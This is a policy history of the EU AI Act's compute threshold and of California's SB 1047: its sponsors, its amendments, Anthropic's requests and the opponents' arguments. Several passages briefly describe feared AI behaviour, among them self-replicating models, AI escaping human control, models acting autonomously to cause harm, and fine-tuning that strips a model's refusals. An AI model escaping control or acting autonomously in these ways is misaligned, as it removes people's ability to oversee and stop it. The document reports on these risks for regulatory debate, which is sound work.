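Neither the articles nor the recitals give a calculation behind the threshold, but the Commission's questions and answers show that it was meant to capture the most advanced models of the day. In December 2023 it did so quite precisely. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 had used about twice the threshold amount of compute, and Gemini Ultra, which Google announced on the day the last trilogue began, had used about five times the threshold amount. Inflection, an American start-up, had reported reaching the threshold with Inflection-2. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler could name only one more model that had probably crossed it, Inflection-2.5, and thought there might be a handful of others.

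Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, objected within two days of the agreement that the threshold was too high. It would cover GPT-4, perhaps Gemini and one or two others, but not other models that he thought also needed the stricter duties. France and Germany had made the opposite complaint, so the negotiators seem to have settled on a position between the two.

Six weeks earlier, the White House had set its threshold to cover the next generation of models. The EU wanted duties for products already in use, so its rule would have applied to some companies as soon as it took effect.

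The meaning of "most advanced" changes as models improve, but the 10^25 threshold is fixed. With compute growing fourfold a year, the Commission would have to quadruple the threshold every year to keep it at half the compute of the leading models. In the roughly 20 months between the deal of December 2023 and August 2025, when the duties began to apply, it would have had to rise tenfold, to the American threshold of 10^26.

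The cost of training will not keep smaller developers below the threshold for long either. The Commission estimates that a training run at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, but it would cost about $7 million at the low rental price for computing hardware that Heim and Koessler assume.

The negotiators expected the threshold to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improved, and Recital 111 calls 10^25 an "initial threshold". Article 51 lets the Commission change the number by a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. It requires the Commission to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update.

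### What the negotiators expected of coming models

Recital 110 is the best evidence that negotiators were thinking well beyond ChatGPT. Its list of systemic risks includes models that copy themselves (which no chatbot on sale in 2023 was doing), models that train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI that does not do what people want and that they cannot easily stop.

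But the negotiators took most of this list from elsewhere, and in the recital they attributed it to "international approaches". The passage on self-replication is almost word for word from the code of conduct that the G7 published on 30 October 2023. The words about control come from the declaration that governments signed at the UK's AI Safety Summit two days later. France, Germany and Italy had wanted to rely on the same G7 process instead of binding rules, so negotiators could agree to its list of dangers without taking a view on how soon they would arrive. The recital also covers discrimination, disinformation and accidents, which were familiar from existing systems.

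What the participants said at the time supports this. In April 2023, a dozen MEPs working on the Act responded to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. The MEPs agreed that AI was advancing faster than policymakers had expected and promised rules for foundation models, but distanced themselves from the letter's more alarmist claims. Artigas, welcoming the December deal, spoke of "a fast-evolving technological environment". The reported disputes in November were about Mistral, penalties and who should write the rules.

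The duties help to separate the two motives. ChatGPT's popularity is enough to explain the copyright policy, the training summary, the information for companies that build on a model, and a test that counts business users. CSIS describes the EU as having "scrambled" to cover generative models, which seems right for these provisions. But developers must also notify the Commission during training and reduce risks from development itself, and these duties make sense only if the next model might be considerably more dangerous than the last.

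That falls well short of expecting artificial general intelligence within a few years, and neither the recitals nor these statements give a date for it. The AI researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed that autumn generally did not expect it so soon either.

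## 2023 to 2024: The advocacy groups behind SB 1047

Most of the leading AI companies are based in California, and the state's legislature was the first in the United States to pass a frontier AI bill. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with three outside groups as sponsors. Opponents soon complained that these groups had written it.

### What a bill sponsor does

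In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside person or organisation that suggests the bill or helps to write it. The legislator who introduces the bill is called its author, whereas in Congress that member is called the sponsor. Shaudi Falamaki Fulp, a former lobbyist, told the public broadcaster KQED that sponsors may draft the legislation, write the talking points and lobby for votes. The legislature's own lawyers still draft the text that members vote on, according to California Globe's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*.

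The practice is common. The political scientist Mary Kroeger found that 40% of the bills introduced between 1993 and 2014 listed an outside sponsor, as did over 60% of those that became law. Sponsored bills did better than otherwise similar bills, though sponsors may also be good at picking bills that will pass. The true share is probably higher, because naming a sponsor is voluntary. Roger Dickinson, a former assemblyman, told KQED that nobody wants to admit that an outsider wrote the bill.

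### Wiener's intent bill

Wiener became interested in AI through lab employees and start-up founders he trusted. He told Lawfare that they had asked him to talk about AI safety, and that he then went to a series of dinners and salons. In September 2023 he introduced SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act. It was an intent bill, which states what the legislature means to do and gives people something to comment on before the full text exists. TIME reported that the bill was less than three pages long.

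*Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, published by Wiener's office, described a framework that already had most of the main ideas of SB 1047. Companies that trained models with more than a certain amount of compute would tell the state which dangers they were testing for and what they would do if they found any. A reviewing body would assess these plans, and a company that failed to take precautions could be liable for the damage. Cloud providers would check the identity of customers who rented enough compute to train a frontier model. The state would also build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small developers.

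Wiener's bill didn't set a number for the compute threshold, and he told TIME that legislators would have to decide whether liability should fall on companies or on individual staff. He didn't think any existing California agency could enforce the rules straight away.

His office had consulted the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. Its founder, Paul Christiano, wanted AI companies to have clear policies for spotting early signs of dangerous capabilities, and SB 294 would have required roughly that. AI safety researchers had therefore influenced the plan before the later sponsors formally joined.

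### The three sponsors

After publishing SB 294, Wiener asked three groups to help him turn it into a full bill. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of them, told a podcast run by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the groups had put "technical meat on the bones".

Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the sponsors of Wiener's bill. Its parent, the Center for AI Safety, does technical research and is best known for a 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. US tax law restricts lobbying by charities like the Center, so the Center set up the Action Fund as a separate body. According to Calvin, it did so partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for help.

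The Center had received about $10 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to Pirate Wires (2024), a technology news site critical of the bill. Open Philanthropy is closely tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and often gives priority to preventing human extinction. The foundation gives away the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, so Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) names Moskovitz as the donor. The grants funded the Center as a whole, including its research as well as its advocacy.

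Encode Justice, a youth organisation founded by Sneha Revanur, had worked on fairness in AI as well as safety. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill and drew on anonymous allies for its account, says teenagers built the group into a movement of about a thousand people in four years. Its main contribution seems to have been political. Late in the campaign it recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. According to Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, some of them dismissed the idea of catastrophic risk but supported the bill anyway.

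Economic Security California Action is a progressive group whose director, Teri Olle, was mainly concerned that a few companies dominated the AI market. She saw CalCompute as a way to open up that market. Astral Codex Ten credits the group with inventing CalCompute, but the cluster was already in SB 294, and Wiener's office said the idea built on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. Either the group was advising Wiener earlier than Calvin's account suggests, or the blog gives the group too much credit.

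### Writing SB 1047

President Biden issued his executive order on AI seven weeks after Wiener published SB 294. The drafters adopted the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. Wiener told KQED that SB 1047 drew heavily on the order, and Calvin said the bill addressed the same dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human control.

AI companies also had input on the bill. Wiener said in an interview with Albergotti (2024), *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*, that he had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. He also said he had spent nearly a year meeting people with different views and had made "quite a few changes" before introducing it. Calvin said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast debate from the spring of 2024, that the sponsors gave technical advice and suggested language, while Wiener and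 his legislative director made the final decisions. Calvin had an interest in playing down his own side's role, but no one on Wiener's staff seems to have contradicted him.

Wiener and the sponsors said they were legislating for future models. His office wrote in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that a model above the threshold would be "substantially more powerful than any system that exists today". Wiener said at a hearing that summer that such models would exist "in the near future", ABC News reported in *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies*. Fortune (2024) gave the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI was still developing.

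The advocacy groups did not predict when a model would be able to help build a weapon or escape control. Calvin called himself "very uncertain" and argued for acting in 2024 mostly because legislation is slow. He said that AI was on "an exponential curve" and that even after a bill passes, the government needs time to set up what the law requires. He thought legislators would probably be late if they waited until everyone was comfortable.

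Wiener's office did make one numerical claim, in its announcement of SB 294. It cited analyses in which the effective computation used for the largest AI systems had doubled every 3.4 months for much of the previous decade. Over a year, that is growth by a factor of

2^(12/3.4) ≈ 11.5

which is nearly three times the fourfold growth that Heim and Koessler report for training compute. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, a developer would have reached 10^26 operations in about eight months, before Wiener had even introduced SB 1047. In fact it took almost two years. The bill did not depend on the faster figure, but the figure made the matter look more urgent than it was.

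Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers discussed earlier, wrote in her endorsement of SB 294 that AI development was "poised to fuel its own acceleration". Federal bills did not take up this idea until 2026.

Semafor reported in June 2024 that the Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill, and its allies feared Donald Trump would cancel Biden's executive order if he returned to office. They wanted a state law because a president could not revoke it. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

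### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

The Center for AI Policy (2024), an advocacy group in Washington, wanted Congress to go much further. In April 2024 it published a complete draft law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created a federal agency with the power to refuse permission for dangerous models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, went through the draft clause by clause. Its tiers worked like this:

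| Tier | Models covered at first | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Less than 10^24 operations in the final training run | None |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 operations, unless a higher tier applies | Register the training plan, test every month, and stop and report if the model scores 80% on any listed benchmark |
| High concern | At least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain government permits |

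A fourth tier, for "extremely high-concern" systems, would add further precautions. A high-concern model would need separate permits for hardware, training, possessing the weights and deployment. A developer who substantially changed the model would have to apply again. Developers of narrow systems such as weather forecasting could use a form of less than two pages. The agency could require insurance and would have emergency powers. Green-Lowe, the Center's director, said these powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval.

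The medium tier started at a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold. Google had used more compute than that to train PaLM in 2022, and by Heim and Koessler's estimate of computing costs, a developer could reach it for about $700,000. Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, thought this threshold was too low. He worried more about the discretion given to officials, who would score each application partly on the applicant's reputation. A company could spend heavily on preparing a model without knowing whether it would be allowed to release it, and the agency could shut out newcomers it disliked. He liked the insurance requirement. Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the whole scheme "abjectly unconstitutional".

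No member of Congress had agreed to sponsor the bill when it came out, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in the forum post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). By July the Center had turned to cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection, citing a "difficult legislative environment" in *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024). It published a revised licensing bill in 2025 but ran out of money the same year. Green-Lowe wrote in a public appeal that the usual donors had declined to keep funding the Center.

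SB 1047 looks fairly moderate by comparison. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that many people in AI safety wanted licensing, strict liability or government testing, but that his bill included none of these. The groups that worried about catastrophic risk disagreed about what to ask for, and their donors did not pay for everything.

### The dispute over Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

In July 2024 Pirate Wires accused the Action Fund of having written SB 1047 "in all but name". The publication's main target was Dan Hendrycks, the AI researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks had publicly defended the bill's provisions in detail and testified for it on 2 July. Two weeks later, Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded, launched publicly with tools for testing and securing AI models. At that point, the bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors. Pirate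 Wires argued that Hendrycks might profit from a market he was helping to create.

Hendrycks replied that the auditors would work like accountants, asking developers "did you actually do the stuff you said you did". He added that Gray Swan did not plan to offer audits. Pirate Wires answered that a developer would still need test results to show the auditor, and that Gray Swan's product Shade could supply them. This is a fair point, since a company can profit from a compliance rule without being the auditor. But a developer could also run its own tests or buy them from someone else, and Pirate Wires had no evidence that Hendrycks had shaped the audit clause to suit his company. The site also had to correct its claim that the state's proposed new regulator would choose the auditors.

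On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake, which Astral Codex Ten puts at about $20 million, and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Gray Swan also said that it had no position on the bill and would not become a compliance auditor. Hendrycks also advised Elon Musk's company xAI, which the bill would have covered once the company trained a large enough model. He told TIME that he held no xAI shares and took a salary of one dollar a year.

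Hendrycks removed the financial conflict by divesting, but only after the press had raised it. Legislators should have been told about Gray Swan when they heard him on 2 July. The sponsors' own role was always public. Wiener's office named all three in February, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed them in its April analysis.

The sponsors thought it was their opponents who had more money. Those opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Chamber of Commerce and trade groups representing Google and Amazon. In the sponsors' joint statement on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), Olle blamed "the deep pocketed tech industry", but the statement contains no spending figures. Astral Codex Ten reports that the investor Ron Conway, who apparently lobbied against SB 1047, had given $200,000 to the campaign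 against Governor Newsom's recall in 2021.

Neither that donation nor Open Philanthropy's $10 million shows what anyone spent on SB 1047. Comparing the two sides would require their lobbying filings for 2023 and 2024, which neither the joint statement nor the blog cites. Companies of Google's size could very likely outspend three nonprofits, but the sponsors didn't demonstrate that the companies had done so.

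### What the sponsors changed

The charge that a small network wrote the bill is partly right. People who shared a particular worry about AI did much of the technical drafting, and one of the three groups depended heavily on donors with the same worry. Legislators might well have written a different bill if open-source developers, for example, had advised them.

But by Calvin's account, Wiener had chosen the subject and published the outline before he recruited the sponsors. The threshold came from the White House. The sponsors also lost an important part of the bill in August 2024, when legislators removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state regulator. Calvin said this was partly because Anthropic doubted that California could find the money and technical staff to run it well, and partly because the state had a large budget deficit, so cutting the division helped the bill through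 the appropriations committee.

Both houses then passed the bill, 29 to 9 in the Senate and 49 to 15 in the Assembly. The sponsors reported that more than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, and Wiener complained that the governor's staff had not raised their objections while he could still change the text.

Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored Wiener's next frontier AI bill, SB 53, in 2025. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Secure AI Project as the third sponsor, in place of the Action Fund.

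## February to August 2024: What SB 1047 required and how it was amended

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) suggests that legislators amended it at least nine times before passing it at the end of August. The first version let a developer avoid most of the duties by certifying that its model would be harmless, while the last required anyone who trained a large enough model to test it and take reasonable care that it did not contribute to a catastrophe. The disputes over individual clauses were mostly about how much a company can know about a model before training it, and how responsible the company should be for what other people do with the model afterwards.

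### The bill as introduced

The February text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). It required developers to decide, before training such a model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, even after later modifications.

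A hazardous capability was one that would make any of these harms significantly easier to cause:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

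A developer that could make the determination had to certify it to the state under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not make it had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety and security protocol, and follow official guidance and industry best practice. It then had to test the trained model and could not release it if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

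The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", because a developer can't test a model before training it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in April that the bill only required developers to decide *whether* they could make the determination, and that those who couldn't were still free to train. The committee was right about the text, but it also expected that most developers couldn't make the determination before training, so the exemption would have been of little use at that stage.

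Legislators first tried to save the exemption by amending it. In April they renamed it a "limited duty exemption" (California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024)), and they later asked for "reasonable assurance" that a model wasn't dangerous instead of requiring that the possibility be ruled out. In June the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee removed the exemption. The committee agreed that asking for an assessment of a model that didn't exist yet was confusing, and saw little sense in exempting some models from a bill based on the idea that all very large ones carry risk.

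### The comparable-performance test

The Chamber of Commerce also objected to covering models solely because they performed like one trained with 10^26 operations. It said there was "little to no certainty" about what this would mean in practice, and pointed out that a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. The Senate Judiciary Committee, which was otherwise sympathetic, asked who would choose the benchmarks.

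By 5 June, the bill no longer included the performance test. It now covered a model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Developers could check both conditions from their own records. But a model trained more efficiently could match a covered model and still fall outside the bill, which was the gap the performance test was meant to close.

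The cost condition also raised the threshold somewhat. At the low rental price Heim and Koessler assume, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a developer could have used 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. That limit would have risen as computing became cheaper.

The bill's $100 million condition applied to the computing cost of a single model. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener in August that the condition would not protect start-ups, because many had raised more than $100 million to train models. But a start-up can raise that much without spending all of it on one training run.

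### Other people's modifications

The February text classed any modified copy of a model as a "derivative model" and left most of the duties with the original developer. The Chamber of Commerce thought liability should rest with the user who intended harm. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, warned in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that these duties would lead developers to stop releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download and change.

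Legislators responded by defining how much fine-tuning makes a new model. Under the 5 June text, fine-tuning made a new model if it used more than 25% of the original training compute. The Assembly committee replaced this with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, and in August legislators added a minimum cost of $10 million. Anyone who passed the threshold became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties, while the original developer remained responsible for models fine-tuned below it.

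The committee admitted that this left the original developer with a very hard task. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI says that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth as many. A developer would therefore have to anticipate modifications far larger than those needed to remove a model's safeguards. The committee doubted that anyone could guarantee safety over that range, and its solution was to let the regulator change the threshold later.

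Andreessen Horowitz was right that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, but wrong to suggest that three existing models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold. That threshold counted only compute used to fine-tune a covered model, and no covered models existed yet. The $10 million minimum would have made little difference at first, since 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million even at the low price. It mattered more as a limit on regulators, who could lower the compute threshold but not the dollar minimum.

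### Shutdown and open-weight models

A developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The February version of the bill defined this as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in a person's "custody, control, or possession". It was unclear whether this included the computers of people who had downloaded the weights. If it did, no developer of an open model could comply.

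The Assembly committee limited the shutdown duty to derivatives that the developer controlled, and explained that the shutdown switch could be in the hardware instead of the model. But the new definition of a shutdown still listed "a covered model" without specifying who had to control it. Andreessen Horowitz pointed this out on 2 August, and the final text reads "a covered model controlled by a developer".

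Lofgren also objected that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off. This objection is less convincing for models that run on the developer's own servers, because companies that build on them already depend on the developer to keep them running.

### The August amendments

On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with a larger set of amendments. Wiener said the amendments addressed the industry's "core concerns" but not every request (Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024)).

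SB 1047 originally required companies' senior officers to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, which critical harms a model might cause and how likely their precautions were to fail. Andreessen Horowitz argued that these were matters of judgement, and that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, making the certificates useless. Legislators replaced the certificates with "statements of compliance" and removed the perjury clause.

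SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division to write guidance, accredit auditors and, from 2027, revise the thresholds. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) objected that the Division had a broad and vague mandate in a field without established best practices, and no experience of building frontier models. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, legislators removed the Division from the bill but kept three of its powers. The existing Government Operations Agency would update the compute thresholds, issue safety guidance and regulate auditors. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have to approve the agency's decisions.

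Anthropic's main complaint was that the bill let the attorney general seek large penalties from a company whose precautions fell short, even if nobody had been hurt. The final text allowed these penalties only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

The February text allowed injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, only after harm or an imminent threat. The final text dropped that condition, though Calvin explained that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury anyway. Under the final text, the attorney general could no longer fine a careless company before an accident but could still ask a judge to order it to stop.

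Legislators also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law. A developer would have to act as a reasonable person would in its position, but would not have to promise a result.

### The bill as passed

The final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), used "critical harm" for the catastrophes it was meant to prevent. It kept the $500 million figure for cyberattacks and autonomous conduct but added mass casualties as an alternative, without specifying how many deaths that meant. The Future of Life Institute had asked Wiener to drop the dollar figure because a developer could hardly estimate such damage in a test. A harm didn't count if the model only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

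Before training, a developer had to secure the model, be able to shut it down and adopt a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms, account for later modifications to the model and decide when to shut it down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

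Before release, the developer had to test the model, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add suitable safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of similar companies.

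The other main provisions were:

- **Audits:** an independent auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would publish a redacted report.
- **Incident reports:** developers had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about events that raised the risk of critical harm, such as theft of the weights or a model acting without a user's request.
- **Customer checks:** operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who used enough compute to train a covered model, ask their purpose, keep records for seven years and be able to cut them off.
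- **Whistleblowers:** developers could not stop or punish employees who reported violations or unreasonable risks to the state. This protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks.
- **CalCompute:** a consortium would plan the public computing cluster, if possible within the University of California, but only once the legislature had provided money.

The penalty for a violation that caused harm was up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, which are small compared with a critical harm of $500 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, which could be far larger.

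### What Anthropic asked for and obtained

In its July letter, Anthropic proposed detailed changes to turn the bill from regulation into deterrence. Companies would have to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but they could decide what went into it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability. Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer can't stop a terrorist from using its product, but a developer can train a model to refuse. It also thought deterrence would appeal to honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they didn't believe in but would risk liability if they were wrong. The drawback is that these sceptics would discover their mistake only after a catastrophe.

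| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Before harm, enforce only honesty, the existence and use of a protocol, and action on imminent catastrophic risks | Partly: penalties limited, but injunctions available for any violation |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, and let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds | Division abolished; the agency could also lower the compute thresholds |
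| Remove criminal penalties and the term "perjury" | Yes |
| Remove the duty to publish uniform prices for models and computing | Yes |
| Treat fine-tuning as a new model above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly: $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports | No: 72 hours |
| Remove customer checks | No |
| Exclude contractors from whistleblower protection | No, though contractors could use the developer's reporting system instead of setting up their own |
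| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | No |

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain. It still worried that officials might use audits to impose indirectly the standards they could no longer impose directly. The state's safety guidance would not be binding, but auditors would check whether a company had taken "reasonable care", and the state would write binding rules for auditors.

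A year later, when endorsing SB 53, Anthropic criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. That phrase describes the early versions of SB 1047 better than the final one, which left the details of the protocol to each company, according to Anthropic's own account in August 2024.

### An example: who answers for a fine-tuned model?

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then publishes the weights. A start-up spends $50,000 fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals, then puts the result online. A criminal uses it to attack a power grid and causes $600 million of damage. The criminal is liable under either version of the bill, and under other laws.

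Under the February text, the original company would be the main target. The start-up's version is a derivative model, so the start-up would have almost no duties of its own. The original company would have to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent anyone from using a derivative to cause critical harm. It could defend itself with a positive safety determination, but only if that determination took account of foreseeable modifications. The start-up's version would be a derivative regardless of the amount of fine-tuning, even if the start-up had spent $28 million and used 4 × 10^25 operations.

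Under the final text, the start-up that spent $50,000 still has no duties under the bill, because it is far below both fine-tuning thresholds. The original company is responsible only if it failed to take reasonable care and its model "materially enabled" the attack. It is not responsible if the criminal could have done the same with a search engine. It probably is responsible if it knew from its tests that cheap fine-tuning would produce a capable hacking tool and released the weights anyway. The penalty for a first violation would be up to $20 million, plus any damages. The start-up that spent $28 million now counts as a developer and must have its own protocol, tests and audits.

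The final text is badly drafted on this point. Under a literal reading, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost *more* than $10 million, so the $50,000 version would fall outside both categories. Calvin's summary suggests that legislators wanted to spare small fine-tuners but not the original developer. A court could probably still have held the company responsible, since its own model had to be safe against later modification.

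### The clauses that depended on a forecast

Wiener explained the 10^26 threshold to the Senate Judiciary Committee as a guess about the next generation of models. No existing model had reached it. Tests suggested that the largest models were not yet hazardous but showed warning signs, so nobody could rule out that much larger ones would be hazardous. He was predicting only that such models would need testing, not that they would be dangerous.

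The Assembly committee thought this forecast could be wrong in either direction. Smaller models might become dangerous, or models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless and overwhelm the regulator with unnecessary paperwork. The state therefore had to update both compute thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Andreessen Horowitz complained that this power had no "guardrails", but the regulator had to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards, and it could not change the $100 million condition. If cheaper computing brought the cost of dangerous models below that amount, only the legislature could extend the law to them.

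The start dates were also forecasts. In June, the Assembly committee wanted developers, starting in 2028, to obtain an auditor's certificate before releasing a model. The final bill instead required yearly audits from January 2026, although the state had until January 2027 to write the rules for auditors. Penalties for harmful violations would also have started in January 2026, more than ten months after the release of Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, the first models estimated to be above the threshold.

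## Summer 2024: The dispute over hypothetical risk and Newsom's veto

While legislators were amending SB 1047, many of its opponents objected to its aim of preventing disasters that no AI model had yet caused. They wrote to Wiener, the Assembly and Governor Newsom, while several of the best-known AI researchers wrote in the bill's defence. The opponents made five main claims: the danger was speculative, nobody could test for it, the law should regulate uses of AI instead of models, the bill would harm open research, and Congress should decide.

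### Was the danger hypothetical?

Zoe Lofgren complained in her August letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats, that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring existing harms such as discrimination, misinformation and sexual deepfakes. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024), the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also criticized the bill for ignoring bias and deepfakes. Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, warned Newsom against "fear-mongering about AI's hypothetical harms" in TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024).

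Wiener answered Lofgren four days after her letter, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He explained that California's legislature usually deals with one problem per bill, and he listed nine other AI bills on subjects such as deepfakes and discrimination. He was clearly right, since a bill about biological weapons doesn't stop legislators from passing another about deepfakes, and Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that September.

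Wiener also denied that the bill was about "Terminator" scenarios, writing that it was about new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks. He told KQED that people were already attempting such harms and that AI might make them easier. His description fits most of the bill but omits its clause on models that cause a catastrophe by acting autonomously.

The most prominent reply came from the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they argued that if the risks really were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But companies would have to pay for audits, record-keeping and lawyers even if the risks were not real. Their better, more modest argument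 was that the risks were probable enough to justify testing, though they admitted that the nature and timing were uncertain.

### The missing tests

Lofgren's other main objection was that the science wasn't ready. The bill referred developers to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that did not exist yet, and nobody had standardised tests to show whether a model could cause a critical harm. Meta also told Wiener that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing he had in mind, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

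After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, told the Assembly's speaker that the bill still lacked an "evidentiary basis" (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They cited the research that attributes sudden jumps in models' abilities to the way the models are scored. But that research is about whether abilities appear suddenly, and a model can also acquire a dangerous ability gradually. Lofgren and Eshoo preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Such controls are sensible for those weapons but wouldn't help against cyberattacks.

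Wiener replied that NIST had just published a detailed draft on preventing misuse, and that the largest developers had already promised the White House and an international summit in Seoul that they would test their models. He wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for complete standards. His evidence of danger was weaker, because it consisted of informed opinions about a trend. He quoted an expert who had tested a model and thought such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" within a year, and the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected models to be able to create new pathogens soon. Neither opinion was a measurement of how much a model helps an attacker, which SB 1047 would have required developers to try to measure.

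In its August letter to Newsom, Anthropic argued that because the science was immature, legislators should avoid prescribing methods too early, but should also give companies a reason to develop better ones instead of spending only on more capable models.

### Motors, blenders and bombs

Ng's main argument was that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than models, because safety is a property of applications. In *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California’s Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone*, he compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If manufacturers were liable for the bombs, he argued, they would stop making motors or make them too small to be useful. Andreessen Horowitz added that the bill would bring little benefit because federal law already prohibits weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks.

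The comparison between AI models and motors is weak because a model, unlike a motor, could explain to its user how to build a bomb. Anthropic also told Newsom that AI is more "adaptable, intelligent, and programmable" than most general-purpose technologies, so a developer's precautions can greatly reduce misuse.

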